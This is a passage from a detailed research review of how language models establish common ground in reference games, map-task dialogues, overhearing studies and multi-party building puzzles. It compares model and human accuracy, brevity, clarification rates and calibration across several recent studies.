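Under the second prompt, GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in a total of 59 words in round one and 33 in round five, using labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". Its labels were short from the start, at about five words per basket before any partner had accepted them, whereas people begin with longer descriptions and shorten them once they see that a name works. The model also sometimes kept an ambiguous label across rounds, such as "dark round basket", which fitted several baskets. The two prompts also differ in their output format and in the reasoning they ask for, so the instruction to be brief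 may not explain the whole difference in results.

The first study's prompt may also account for much of the needless checking. AI matchers asked for confirmation of baskets that could hardly be mistaken for any other. Their required answer format included a field for a question, and they were instructed to fill it with a confirming question even when only one basket seemed to fit. In one game, a human director had to confirm in two successive rounds that a rabbit-shaped basket had little feet, and by the third round was mentioning the feet unasked.

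That person adopted the model's words, which seems to be more common than the reverse. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary of the results, people adopted the model's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

### Does reasoning help?

GPT-5.2 played with its reasoning off, so Zeng and colleagues ran some further games between AIs with reasoning on. They also tried a simpler prompt and paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In each pair, the first model named is the director.

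| Percentage of baskets placed correctly | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 pairs, as in the main study | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Simpler prompt | 100 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Low reasoning | 100 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| High reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
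| Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

Apart from the first row, each row comes from only one or two games, and a single basket changes accuracy by 8.3 points. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in the reasoning rows because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right has little or no room to improve. It seems more relevant that all three reasoning conditions ended with 11 or 12 right, while the pairs without reasoning averaged about nine. If that holds up with more games, reasoning prevented many of the errors. It did not make the dialogues short, since the pairs still wrote over 1,100 words in every round.

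The rows with Claude are odd because GPT-5.2 and Claude did hardly better in their last round than picking baskets at random, which would get about one in 18 right. Two capable models that wrote over 1,300 words about 12 baskets must have understood more than that. They may have skipped a slot, which would put every later basket in the wrong position.

### Can the models see the baskets?

Trouble recognizing the baskets would explain a low score but not a score that falls over the rounds, because the baskets are the same in every round. GPT-5.2 also placed 92 percent of them correctly in round one when another copy of the model described them. It could still have trouble with people's descriptions, as later models do.

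Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight models as matchers in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, partly on these baskets. They took first-round descriptions from 14 human games and varied how much of each description the matcher received. GPT-5.4 played the director and answered any questions. The table shows how far three of the models fell short of the human matchers, in percentage points.

| What the matcher received | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
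|---|---|---|---|
| The full description, no questions allowed | −23.8 | −20.2 | −10.7 |
| The full description, questions allowed | −20.8 | −18.5 | −8.3 |
| One vague detail, questions allowed | −22.0 | −25.0 | −8.3 |
| Nothing, yes-or-no questions only | −51.8 | −50.0 | −44.0 |

The first row shows real difficulty in matching people's words to pictures. The comparison somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because Wang and Rambow kept only games in which the human matcher got at least 80 percent right. Another person reading the same descriptions would probably do a little worse. On a different set of basket photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human accuracy when it started from one vague detail.

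All eight models also tended to do better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with descriptions written by people. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how people describe things, and pairing a model with a copy of itself leaves that difficulty out.

Gemini does no worse in the third row than in the second, and GPT-5.4 drops by only about a point, so these models can notice that a description is too vague and ask for what they need. Scores in the last row are much lower, but that test is very hard. Telling 18 baskets apart takes four or five yes-or-no questions even with perfect questions, and the matcher had at most ten turns per target, which allows five questions if the answers count as turns. No people played this version, so the gap is between the models and people who had been given descriptions.

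The models were poor at detecting their own mistakes. Their stated confidence was higher than their accuracy justified, and in the two conditions with a description and questions, they changed an earlier choice only 49 times in 8,576. Of those changes, 26 corrected an error and 5 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with tangrams from 52 to about 61 percent when it could ask questions, but without questions its accuracy stayed near 50 percent.

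GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from the first half of 2026, are the newest models in any published test with these baskets. No one appears to have published a study of basket games between people and a model newer than GPT-5.2.

### Naming tangrams with a person

The best evidence on whether a model tracks what its partner has understood comes from a simpler game. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs name ten tangram figures, five times each, swapping roles every turn. The director sent one description, the matcher clicked on a figure and could not ask questions, and both then saw which figure the director had meant. The AI player was GPT-5 with low reasoning.

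| | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the start | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | in between | about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 did poorly at first, so their long descriptions were not enough on their own. They improved because each turn ended by showing both players which figure the description referred to. This gave them a basis for common knowledge in Lewis's sense, and the matcher could look up the answer the next time it received a similar description. GPT-5 can evidently use a shared history, but it doesn't use it to shorten its descriptions.

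Pairs of a person and GPT-5 received the same feedback but gained much less from it. In pairs of people, 68 percent of the descriptions of the figures were analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 percent when GPT-5 was paired with itself. GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles instead.

Jones and colleagues then compared how much of a description a pair reused after it had worked and after it had failed. Every combination of director and matcher reused more after a success, except when GPT-5 directed a person, where success made no significant difference. GPT-5 did reuse more after a success when it directed a copy of itself, so it has the ability. Repeating what worked is the simplest way to use evidence of understanding, and GPT-5 didn't do it reliably with people.

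In a second experiment, the prompt told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and it reused more wording after successes. Its accuracy with people rose slightly but remained far below that of human pairs. So the length and style of its descriptions, and its tendency to ignore the partner's success, explain only part of the gap. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and GPT-5 see different likenesses in the same figure, and a phrase like "leaping dancer" helps only a partner who also sees a dancer.

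The 1986 pair who settled for "your monk" and "my machine-gun" could talk it over, but the matchers in this study could only click. Conversation might have closed some of the gap, although the human pairs did well under the same restriction. The researchers had also tuned the prompt by watching copies of GPT-5 play each other, which is a poor guide to what helps a person. The prompt did raise the share of people paired with the model who took their partner for a human, from 12 to 59 percent.

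### Training a model to say less the second time

Instructions have to anticipate the situation, so some researchers have tried to train the habit in. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples from 2,000 television scripts. A program found places where a character mentions something at length and later mentions it again more briefly. From these the researchers made two kinds of training pair:

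- For a later mention, the model should prefer the short phrase that the character used over a repeat of the long one. There were 11,106 such pairs.
- For a first mention, it should prefer the long phrase over the short one, so that it doesn't use a nickname nobody has heard yet. There were 10,135 of these.

They also taught the model to write a special marker before any repeated mention, so that it decides whether a thing is new before choosing words for it. During this training, a penalty kept its other predictions close to the original model's.

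The test was a word game unlike anything in the scripts. The speaker and listener see the same four everyday items, such as a dustpan, and the speaker has to describe one without using its name. Each item comes up six times. After this training, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 shortened its messages by 26 percent, from 42 characters to 31. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, shortened its messages by 14 percent. The listener, GPT-4o-mini, became more accurate over the game even though the messages got shorter. The untrained models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. Scores on a broad test of other abilities barely changed.

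People shortened their descriptions to 17 characters. This figure excludes the 35.5 percent of human players who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the rules required it.

This training teaches a model to use shorter names for things that are mentioned repeatedly. It doesn't teach the model to check whether the listener understood the first name, because the training pairs don't record that. A model trained this way might shorten a description the listener had just failed to understand. Hua and colleagues mention returning to longer wording when a listener is confused as future work.

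### How often chatbots ask

In all these games, the model was told that the aim was to be understood, a hint that ordinary chats don't include. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label the grounding acts in about 55,000 public ChatGPT conversations and 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample.

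| Share of turns | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant says much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Users asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as often as human assistants did. Shaikh and colleagues stress that chatbots clarify only a third as often as their users, but the chatbots' clarification rate of 2 percent is no lower than that of human assistants. The human assistants were handling well-defined requests, which left less to clarify, and their users seldom had to correct them. Users had to correct the chatbots in nearly one turn in five, so a rate that suited the human assistants was too low for the chatbots.

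Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In the ChatGPT logs, 12 percent of users' first turns signalled a problem, and after one such turn there was a 30 percent chance that the next would too. Some of this must be because hard requests cause repeated trouble whatever the assistant does.

Shaikh and colleagues used the logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests. For each request, the best response is to ask a clarifying question, offer a follow-up or simply answer. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were right 23 percent of the time on average, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. They were right 96 percent of the time when a plain answer was best, and 2 percent of the time otherwise. When a separate program predicted which requests would lead to trouble and added an instruction to ask, the smaller Llama model reached 54 percent.

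That gain is partly circular, because a program trained in the same way chose the test requests, and that program's predictions were only modestly better than chance. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, the expected response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, but many people who type that would rather have a list of causes.

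## Reading conversations between people with different maps

A model that plays a game can lose points because it misunderstood its partner, saw the picture badly or lost its place. In a reading test, the model instead receives a conversation between two people and judges whether they meant the same thing by a phrase, which is the judgement Ruth and Omar got wrong. Nan Li, Albert Gatt and Massimo Poesio built such a test from recordings of people giving each other directions with maps that didn't match.

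### Two maps and one route

The recordings come from the Map Task. The Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) designed it, and Anne Anderson and colleagues published the corpus in 1991. Two people sit facing each other, each with a paper map that the other cannot see. One of them, the giver, has a map with a route on it and describes the route aloud. The other, the follower, tries to draw it on a map that has no route. The corpus contains 128 conversations between 64 Glasgow undergraduates. To score a pair, the researchers lay a one-centimetre grid over the maps and count the squares between the two routes.

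The maps show landmarks as small labelled drawings. The speakers know from the start that the maps differ, but they have to find out how. According to HCRC, landmarks that aren't the same on both maps differ in one of three ways:

- **Presence.** The landmark is on one map but not the other.
- **Name.** The same drawing stands in the same place under different labels, such as "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs".
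- **Number.** The landmark appears twice on the giver's map, once close to the route and once further away. The follower has only the distant one.

The third kind is a trap much like Ruth and Omar's game. A follower who hears the landmark's name finds it on their own map and has no reason to doubt that it is the right one. Unlike "dark", the names are not a matter of degree, so any misunderstanding has to come from the different views.

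### Recording what each person meant

The corpus's original labels linked each phrase to a landmark by name. Both copies of a duplicated landmark had the same label, so the labels could not show when two people had different copies in mind. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) give each drawing its own label and record, for every phrase, which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener took it to mean.

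OpenAI's GPT-5 did the labelling. For each of 13,077 phrases, it read the conversation up to the end of the current leg of the route, along with a list of the landmarks on both maps, and answered up to five questions:

1. Is the speaker only asking whether a landmark exists, or denying it, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the listener react to the phrase at all?
3. Does the listener take it in, without mishearing it or asking for a repeat?
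4. Does the listener connect it to a particular landmark?
5. Is that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that the listener has to imagine where it is?

A phrase is pending, meaning the two people have not yet grounded it, if the answer to the first question is yes or the answer to any of the next three is no. Otherwise, the phrase is aligned if both people have the same landmark in mind and misunderstood if they don't. A phrase can be aligned even if one person has to imagine the landmark, since a follower can agree on the position of a mill that isn't on the follower's map.

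Li and colleagues give a simplified example of the scheme. The giver's map has two parked vans, and the follower's has only the lower one. The giver means the upper van and says "go to the parked van", and the follower acknowledges. The giver isn't asking whether the van exists, and the follower has reacted, heard correctly and found a van, so the phrase passes the first four questions. But the giver's label is the upper van and the follower's is the lower one, so the phrase counts as misunderstood. The old labels would have recorded "parked van" for both. A correction ("No!") reveals the mistake only afterwards.

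Of the 13,077 phrases, 9,435 (72.1 percent) were aligned, 3,403 were pending and only 239 were misunderstood. Misunderstandings averaged fewer than two per conversation, and almost half concerned the duplicated landmarks.

| How the landmark differs between the maps | Landmarks | Phrases | Misunderstood | Share misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 132 | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Name | 20 | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
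| Presence | 99 | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Number | 16 | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

The total number of misunderstandings depends on whether different names for the same landmark count as aligned. When the giver says "the old mill" and the follower's map has a "mill wheel" in the same place, the two soon work out that they mean the same thing, so Li and colleagues count such phrases as aligned. Without that rule, there would be 924 misunderstandings. Most of the few misunderstandings about identical landmarks come from similar names, such as "white mountain" and "slate mountain".

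A landmark can also move back and forth between the three states. In one conversation, the giver has two vast meadows and the follower has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks "a vast meadow", the giver repeats the words, and now each has a different meadow in mind. When the follower says that the meadow is just below the blacksmiths and carpenters, the giver switches to the upper one, and the phrase becomes aligned. Over twenty utterances later, the giver mentions a vast meadow again, again meaning the lower one. The follower cannot place it, so the phrase is pending. The pair had grounded the upper meadow, but using the same name again did not preserve that agreement.

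Pairs in the corpus never reached agreement on 331 of the 1,665 landmarks they mentioned. Li and colleagues suggest that people drop a landmark when agreeing on it isn't worth the effort, as the grounding criterion would predict.

### How far to trust the labels

One of the researchers checked GPT-5's answers on 504 phrases from three conversations and found at least one error in 28 of them, or 5.6 percent. This is good for such a detailed scheme, but at that rate about 730 of the 13,077 phrases would contain an error, three times the number of misunderstandings. Not every error changes a phrase's state, but the 504 phrases should include only about nine misunderstandings, too few to show much about how well GPT-5 recognises them.

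GPT-5 missed one large misunderstanding that the researchers know of. The giver mistook the finish for the start, and the two people talked at cross purposes for almost half the conversation. Li and colleagues think GPT-5 missed this partly because it could see both maps, which made it overestimate how much each person knew. If so, there may be more misunderstandings than GPT-5 marked.

The last reply in the meadow conversation is hard to judge. After the giver's final "a vast meadow", the follower says "right" and asks where to stop the line. A reader could take that "right" as acceptance, but GPT-5 labelled the phrase pending, and nothing in the transcript settles which reading is correct.

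### Do they mean the same thing?

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) turned the labels into a test for vision-language models. The model reads a conversation with one phrase marked and must say whether the two people mean the same landmark by it at that point. The correct answer is "yes" for aligned phrases and "no" for pending and misunderstood ones. The prompt explains that the maps may differ. Depending on the condition, the model also receives one map, both maps, substitutes for the maps, or nothing more. The researchers ran most conditions on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, because it did best in their first trials.

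Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that always answered "yes" would be right 72.1 percent of the time. The researchers mainly used macro-F1. For each of the two answers, this measure combines precision (how often the answer is right when the model gives it) and recall (how many of the cases that call for the answer get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer "no" counts as much as "yes". With both maps, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" about 3,570 times, and 53 percent of those answers were right. It answered "no" to 52 percent of the phrases where "no" was correct, for an F1 of 0.52. Its F1 for "yes" was 0.82, so its macro-F1 was 0.671. The program that always answers "yes" would get 0.84 for "yes" and 0 for "no", for a macro-F1 of 0.419.

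The table gives the results when the model could read the conversation from the beginning to the end of the current leg.

| What the model received besides the conversation | Macro-F1 | "Yes" to aligned phrases | "Yes" to all other phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.591 | 59.0% | 32.3% |
| Both maps | 0.671 | 82.2% | 48.2% |
| Giver's map only | 0.669 | 87.9% | 56.4% |
| Follower's map only | 0.650 | 87.2% | 59.2% |
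| Lists of the landmarks on each map | 0.636 | 75.6% | 46.7% |
| The lists and a description of the differences | 0.668 | 81.0% | 47.2% |
| Two blank images | 0.407 | 22.0% | 9.0% |
| Two maps with unrelated landmarks | 0.402 | 22.2% | 11.6% |

The maps improved the model's score, but the last two columns show that much of the change was a general move towards answering "yes". The model's accuracy rose by about 23 points on aligned phrases but fell from 69.1 to 52.3 percent on pending ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the model takes a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people have agreed on it, and so confuses potential with established common ground.

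The maps also helped the model distinguish aligned phrases from the rest. Without them, it answered "yes" to aligned phrases 27 points more often than to the others, and with them the gap grew to 34 points. A "yes" was right about 82 percent of the time in both conditions. With the maps, the model answered "yes" for 72.7 percent of phrases overall, close to the correct share of 72.1 percent. "Over-prediction of agreement" fairly describes its results on the phrases that needed a "no", but with the conversation alone it had answered "yes" far too rarely.

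Some of those "no" cases test whether a model follows a rule rather than whether it understands the conversation. Of the 504 phrases checked by hand, 82 were pending, 38 of them only because the speaker was asking whether a landmark existed or denying that it did. If the giver asks "Do you have a parked van?" and the follower says yes, the two may well agree by the end of the exchange, but the phrase still counts as pending. The prompt includes this rule, so a model that broke it made a mistake, though not necessarily one about common ground.

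The misunderstood phrases are the cases most like the parked van example. On these, the model was right 47.3 percent of the time without maps and 45.6 percent with both, a difference of only four phrases out of 239. With the follower's map alone, accuracy fell to 25.5 percent, which makes sense because in the van example that map shows only one van. Both maps together contain the evidence needed to suspect a misunderstanding, but the model still missed more than half of them.

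### Descriptions of maps, and blank ones

The increase in "yes" answers does not seem to come simply from the presence of images, because it also occurred in two conditions that used only text. When the model received only the names of the landmarks on each map, it said "yes" much more often. Adding a written description of the differences between the maps brought the result close to that with real maps. The description stated which landmarks appear twice, but the model still answered "yes" to 63 percent of the misunderstood phrases.

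Blank images and maps from an unrelated pair had the opposite effect. The model answered "no" over 80 percent of the time, so images alone do not produce the bias. Li and colleagues interpret this as caution when the images contain nothing useful. The model may also be taking the prompt literally. The prompt describes the images as the two people's maps, so if neither shows a parked van, the model has some reason to answer that they don't share one.

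Longer stretches of conversation helped the model, but less when it had maps. Macro-F1 rose by 0.152 without maps and by 0.078 with both maps when the model was given the conversation from its beginning to the end of the current leg, instead of only the current leg up to the marked phrase. The researchers take this as a sign that a model with maps relies on them instead of following the grounding. The model with maps may also have had less room to improve.

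### A confident wrong answer

Li and colleagues also measured the model's calibration, or how well its confidence (the probability it gave to the answer it chose) matched its accuracy. They grouped answers with similar confidence, then averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

| | All phrases | Aligned phrases | Other phrases | Average confidence |
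|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.235 | 86% |
| Both maps | 0.174 | 0.094 | 0.403 | 91% |
| Follower's map only | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.524 | 93% |

With maps, the model was about as confident on the phrases where it was often wrong as on those where it was usually right. The split between the middle two columns, which the researchers call their strongest evidence for over-prediction, is weaker evidence than that because even a perfectly calibrated model would show such a split. Suppose a model says "yes" with 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time. In the cases where the true answer was "no", it was 80 percent confident and always wrong. The first column avoids this problem, and there the maps improved calibration. Even so, the model's confidence was above 90 percent when its accuracy was about 74 percent, so a user could not rely on that confidence to identify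 doubtful phrases.

### Models that answered differently

The researchers ran four more models with and without the maps: two smaller versions of Qwen3-VL and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Model | "Yes" answers without maps | "Yes" answers with both maps | Macro-F1 with both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.5% | 72.7% | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.3% | 70.7% | 0.566 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 40.0% | 0.510 |
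| Gemma-3-12B | 10.7% | 23.1% | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.8% | 22.5% | 0.411 |

Qwen3-VL-4B, by contrast, answered "yes" less often with maps. Gemma-3-12B answered "yes" more often, but still hardly ever. Both scored slightly below a program that always answers "yes", so they may not have been doing the task in any useful sense.

Li and colleagues suspect that the Gemma models read the hand-drawn maps badly. When asked to list the landmarks, the models made mistakes such as "picker fence" and put some landmarks in the wrong part of the map. Poor map reading can't explain the results of Qwen3-VL-4B, which listed the landmarks better than any other model in the test.

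The researchers chose five small models, with 2 to 12 billion weights, that fit in the memory of a single graphics processor, and switched off step-by-step reasoning. Each model had to answer with one word, so it could not say that the two people probably agreed but ought to check. A larger model that reasons before answering might notice the second van and look for signs of trouble in the conversation. The labels come from GPT-5, which had landmark lists for both maps, so a model with map information may agree with them more often simply because it has the same information. The evidence for the bias comes from one corpus, whose designers chose the mismatches on purpose.

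### The overhearer's disadvantage

A model that reads a finished conversation is an overhearer, and people also understand less as overhearers than as participants. In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had people listen to others matching picture cards and try to match the cards themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. The partners matched nearly every card. Overhearers who heard every word got only about 80 percent right in the first round and about 90 percent by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round got 68 to 73 percent right, even if they could pause the recording.

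The partners did better than the overhearers because they could keep the speaker from moving on until they understood. The speaker went on as soon as the partner was satisfied, whether or not the overhearer had found the card.

People also talk differently to someone who was left out of an earlier conversation. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had a director sort the tangram figures with one partner for six rounds and then start again with a second partner, who had spent the first six rounds in one of four places.

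| Where the second partner had been | Seconds for their first round | Director's words per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, silent but included | 70 | 15 |
| In the next room, hearing everything and seeing the figures on a monitor | 128 | 23 |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 217 | 46 |
| In the next room, doing something else | 196 | 30 |

People who had heard the whole conversation without seeing the figures did no better than people who had heard nothing. Those who heard the conversation are the closest human comparison for a model that reads a transcript without maps. The first two rows are more surprising. Directors used fewer words with the partner who had sat beside them, even though both partners had seen and heard the same things and the director knew it. Each row is based on only eight groups of students, and the times reflect the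 director's caution as well as the partner's understanding.

Wang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models as overhearers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. They used unpublished 2001 recordings of ten pairs of students matching pictures of baskets and dogs for four rounds each. The matchers had 13 pictures for 10 targets and got every one right. The models received the transcript and the 13 pictures and had to list the 10 targets in order. The three strongest averaged between 46 and 77 percent, depending on the round and the pictures. The open models never scored above 43 percent, and the lowest result was 4.4 percent, below the 7.7 percent expected from random picks.

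Wang and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike human overhearers, do not improve as they hear more. This is true of most of the models, but GPT-4o and Gemini gained about 3.5 points per round when they heard the dog conversations from the first round onward. Schober and Clark's listeners gained about 3 points per round on the cards used in their study. Descriptions also halved in length by the second round, so a model whose score held steady was doing equally well with shorter descriptions. The comparison with people who scored 100 percent is also uneven, because those people could ask questions and nobody tested human overhearers on these recordings.

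In a follow-up test, the researchers cut the first-round transcripts into separate descriptions, one per picture. GPT-4o's accuracy on dogs rose by 15.8 points, but its gain on baskets was small enough that it could have been due to chance. This suggests that much of the difficulty with the dogs was in working out which part of a long conversation belonged to which picture. Telling the models the right answers after each round made no significant difference.

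Taking part in the conversation seems to help newer models less than it helps people. In Wang and Rambow's 2026 basket test, letting the models ask questions about a full description narrowed their gap to human matchers by only 2 or 3 points. In a 1989 study, people who could speak scored about 20 points higher than those who could only listen.

### Learning to talk from other people's conversations

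In *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue that this position is built into how developers make dialogue models. A model trained on transcripts learns to continue other people's conversations. The people who label the transcripts did not take part in those conversations either, and the judges who rate a model's replies often only read the replies. The model therefore learns what a speaker did at each point without access to what the speaker had understood, which determined whether they asked a question or carried on. The transcript also records only one reaction at each point, although another person might reasonably have reacted differently.

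They tested the second point with CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a scene and the other rebuilds it from clip art without seeing the original. Three people looked at 90 moments from recorded games and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The original player had asked in exactly half of them. The three judges' rates of asking ranged from 36 to 85 percent, and they agreed little with each other, with an average kappa of 0.18 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers added the original player as a fourth judge, the average fell to 0.06.

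The three people had an average F1 of 0.51 against the original player's decisions, which Madureira and Schlangen describe as not much above the best models' 0.41. The two scores are hard to compare because the F1 expected by chance depends on how often the correct answer is "ask". On a set where half the answers are "ask", flipping a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5 and always asking gives 0.67, so the three people did no better than chance. In the full game, players ask in only about 11 percent of their messages. If the models' score comes from that mix, a coin would get about 0.18 and the models did much better than chance. The pilot is small, but it supports the claim that a transcript gives little information about when a particular person will ask, which would limit what a model can learn from it.

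A model may still be able to learn when asking would be useful. The 2023 OneCommon planner chose its questions by how much information it expected from the answers, without needing to predict when people would ask. Madureira and Schlangen accept that a working system need not copy human habits, but they are concerned with models of how people build common ground. They suggest that such models should learn through trial and error with a partner, so that a misunderstanding has consequences for the model. This requires a good partner, and a simulated one is usually another model trained on transcripts.

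## Building from partial instructions: three directors and one builder

In the Map Task, one person knows the route and the other needs it. In much joint work, though, nobody starts with the whole answer, and people have to assemble it from what each can see. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task of this kind for groups of four.

Three of the four participants are directors. Each has a tablet showing one side of the same structure of large Lego blocks, three squares wide and three layers high, but doesn't know which side it is. The fourth person, the builder, has no picture and is the only one who may touch the blocks. The group finishes when all three directors agree that the structure matches their pictures, and it succeeds if the structure actually matches them.

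The builder has to reconcile the directors' descriptions as well as understand each phrase. Suppose a long red block lies along the front of the structure and ends at a corner. The director with the front view asks for a long red block at the corner, while the director with the left view, who sees only its square end, asks for a small one, and both are right. "Long" isn't vague in the way "dark" is, so the descriptions differ only because the views do. The builder has to work out from the two descriptions that a long block along the front satisfies both directors. In a two-player reference game, the listener only has to find the object that one phrase describes.

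More speakers also complicate common ground. Four people can form 11 groups of two or more, and any of these groups may share a belief that the others lack.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) includes an exchange in which a group takes 23 utterances and about 30 seconds to remove one block. The builder asks whether a block is green, and a director says yes within about a second, but another director turns out to see yellow. After several more rounds, a director says "The long", the builder finds a yellow block that fits, and a director confirms that the bottom one is green. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that the directors saw the same block as different colours, but the directors may have been talking about two blocks, a long yellow one and a green one underneath.

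### Recording what a group agrees on

Zhu and colleagues recorded 33 sessions, totaling nearly 20 hours, and annotated ten of them. Nine of those ten groups succeeded, in about seven minutes on average. The other, Group 7, took almost 54 minutes and failed.

For each recording, two annotators turned speech into statements about blocks, such as "a short blue block is next to a short green one, seen from the second director's side", and logged the builder's moves and everyone's gestures. They agreed almost perfectly on speech and well on the blocks, but only moderately on gestures, mostly because one noticed a gesture that the other missed.

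The annotators also marked whether each person accepted, doubted or rejected each statement. A program then works out the common ground by assuming that people believe what they see, what they say and what their actions imply. When at least two people accept the same statement, the program records it as common ground for only those people. If one of them later expresses doubt, the program removes that person from the group. If someone rejects the statement, the program deletes the shared belief.

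Unlike Traum's grounding acts, this record includes the content of what people agreed on. But the program decides which block a phrase like "the red one" refers to by checking which block the builder handles next. If the builder has misunderstood, the program may record that the director has a belief about the wrong block, so it could miss the kind of failure that Ruth and Omar had.

### Can models keep track?

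Zhu and colleagues gave language models the written annotations and asked them for the state of the structure or the group's shared beliefs. They scored the answers with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of items two sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a model lists 10 relations between blocks, 5 of them correct, and the real structure has 20, it scores 2 × 5 / 30 = 0.33. The table gives average scores at the end of the conversation for the nine successful groups.

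| | Structure, from the builder's moves alone | Structure, from speech, gestures and moves | Shared beliefs, compared with the rules' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion weights) | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as a substitute when it left out answers | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| The three rules | – | 0.37 | – |

Qwen3 clearly beat the rules at predicting the structure. GPT-5-mini did worse than the rules, though over nine groups the difference could be chance.

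The scores in the first column are surprisingly low. Zhu and colleagues derived the list of moves from their record of the structure, so a short program that applied the moves in order would rebuild it exactly. The models probably lost track of the structure as they applied the moves, or had trouble with the answer format. That format also changed between the first two columns, from three views of the structure to a list of relations, so we can't tell from the higher scores in the second column how much speech and gestures helped.

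The third column measures agreement between the models and the rules, so a low score doesn't show which of them was wrong. The models did best on Group 7, the group with the least to track, where Qwen3 and GPT-5-mini both scored a perfect 1.0. Zhu and colleagues explain that this group was so confused that both the rules and the models found hardly any common ground.

### Language models in all four roles

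*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) turns the puzzle into a text-only simulator that language models can play. Each director receives a description of its own wall. On its turn, it writes private reasoning and then a public message. The builder places or removes one block, or asks for clarification. A game lasts 20 turns. Because the private reasoning is recorded, researchers can tell whether a director picked the wrong block or picked the right block and described it badly.

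Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the seven commercial models above the eight open ones on reasoning (0.83 against 0.66) and on messages (0.64 against 0.50). But the commercial models' structures were less complete, with an average progress score of 0.39 against 0.53.

The researchers trace this to what they call correction spirals. Directors that drew more on what only they could see also asked for more removals, often before the board contained any errors. The three directors asked for different blocks to be removed, so the builder spent its turns undoing work.

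Directors with weak messages may also have done well because they interfered less with the builder. To separate the builder's skill from the directors', the simulator offered the builder up to five moves per turn that it had already checked against the target. A builder that just picked from this list would make progress whatever the directors said. Games with silent directors would measure this progress, just as the silent rule did for OneCommon. The grades are also uncertain, because they come from an older model that was weaker than several of those it graded, and no person checked them.

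### Four maxims as a test of instructions

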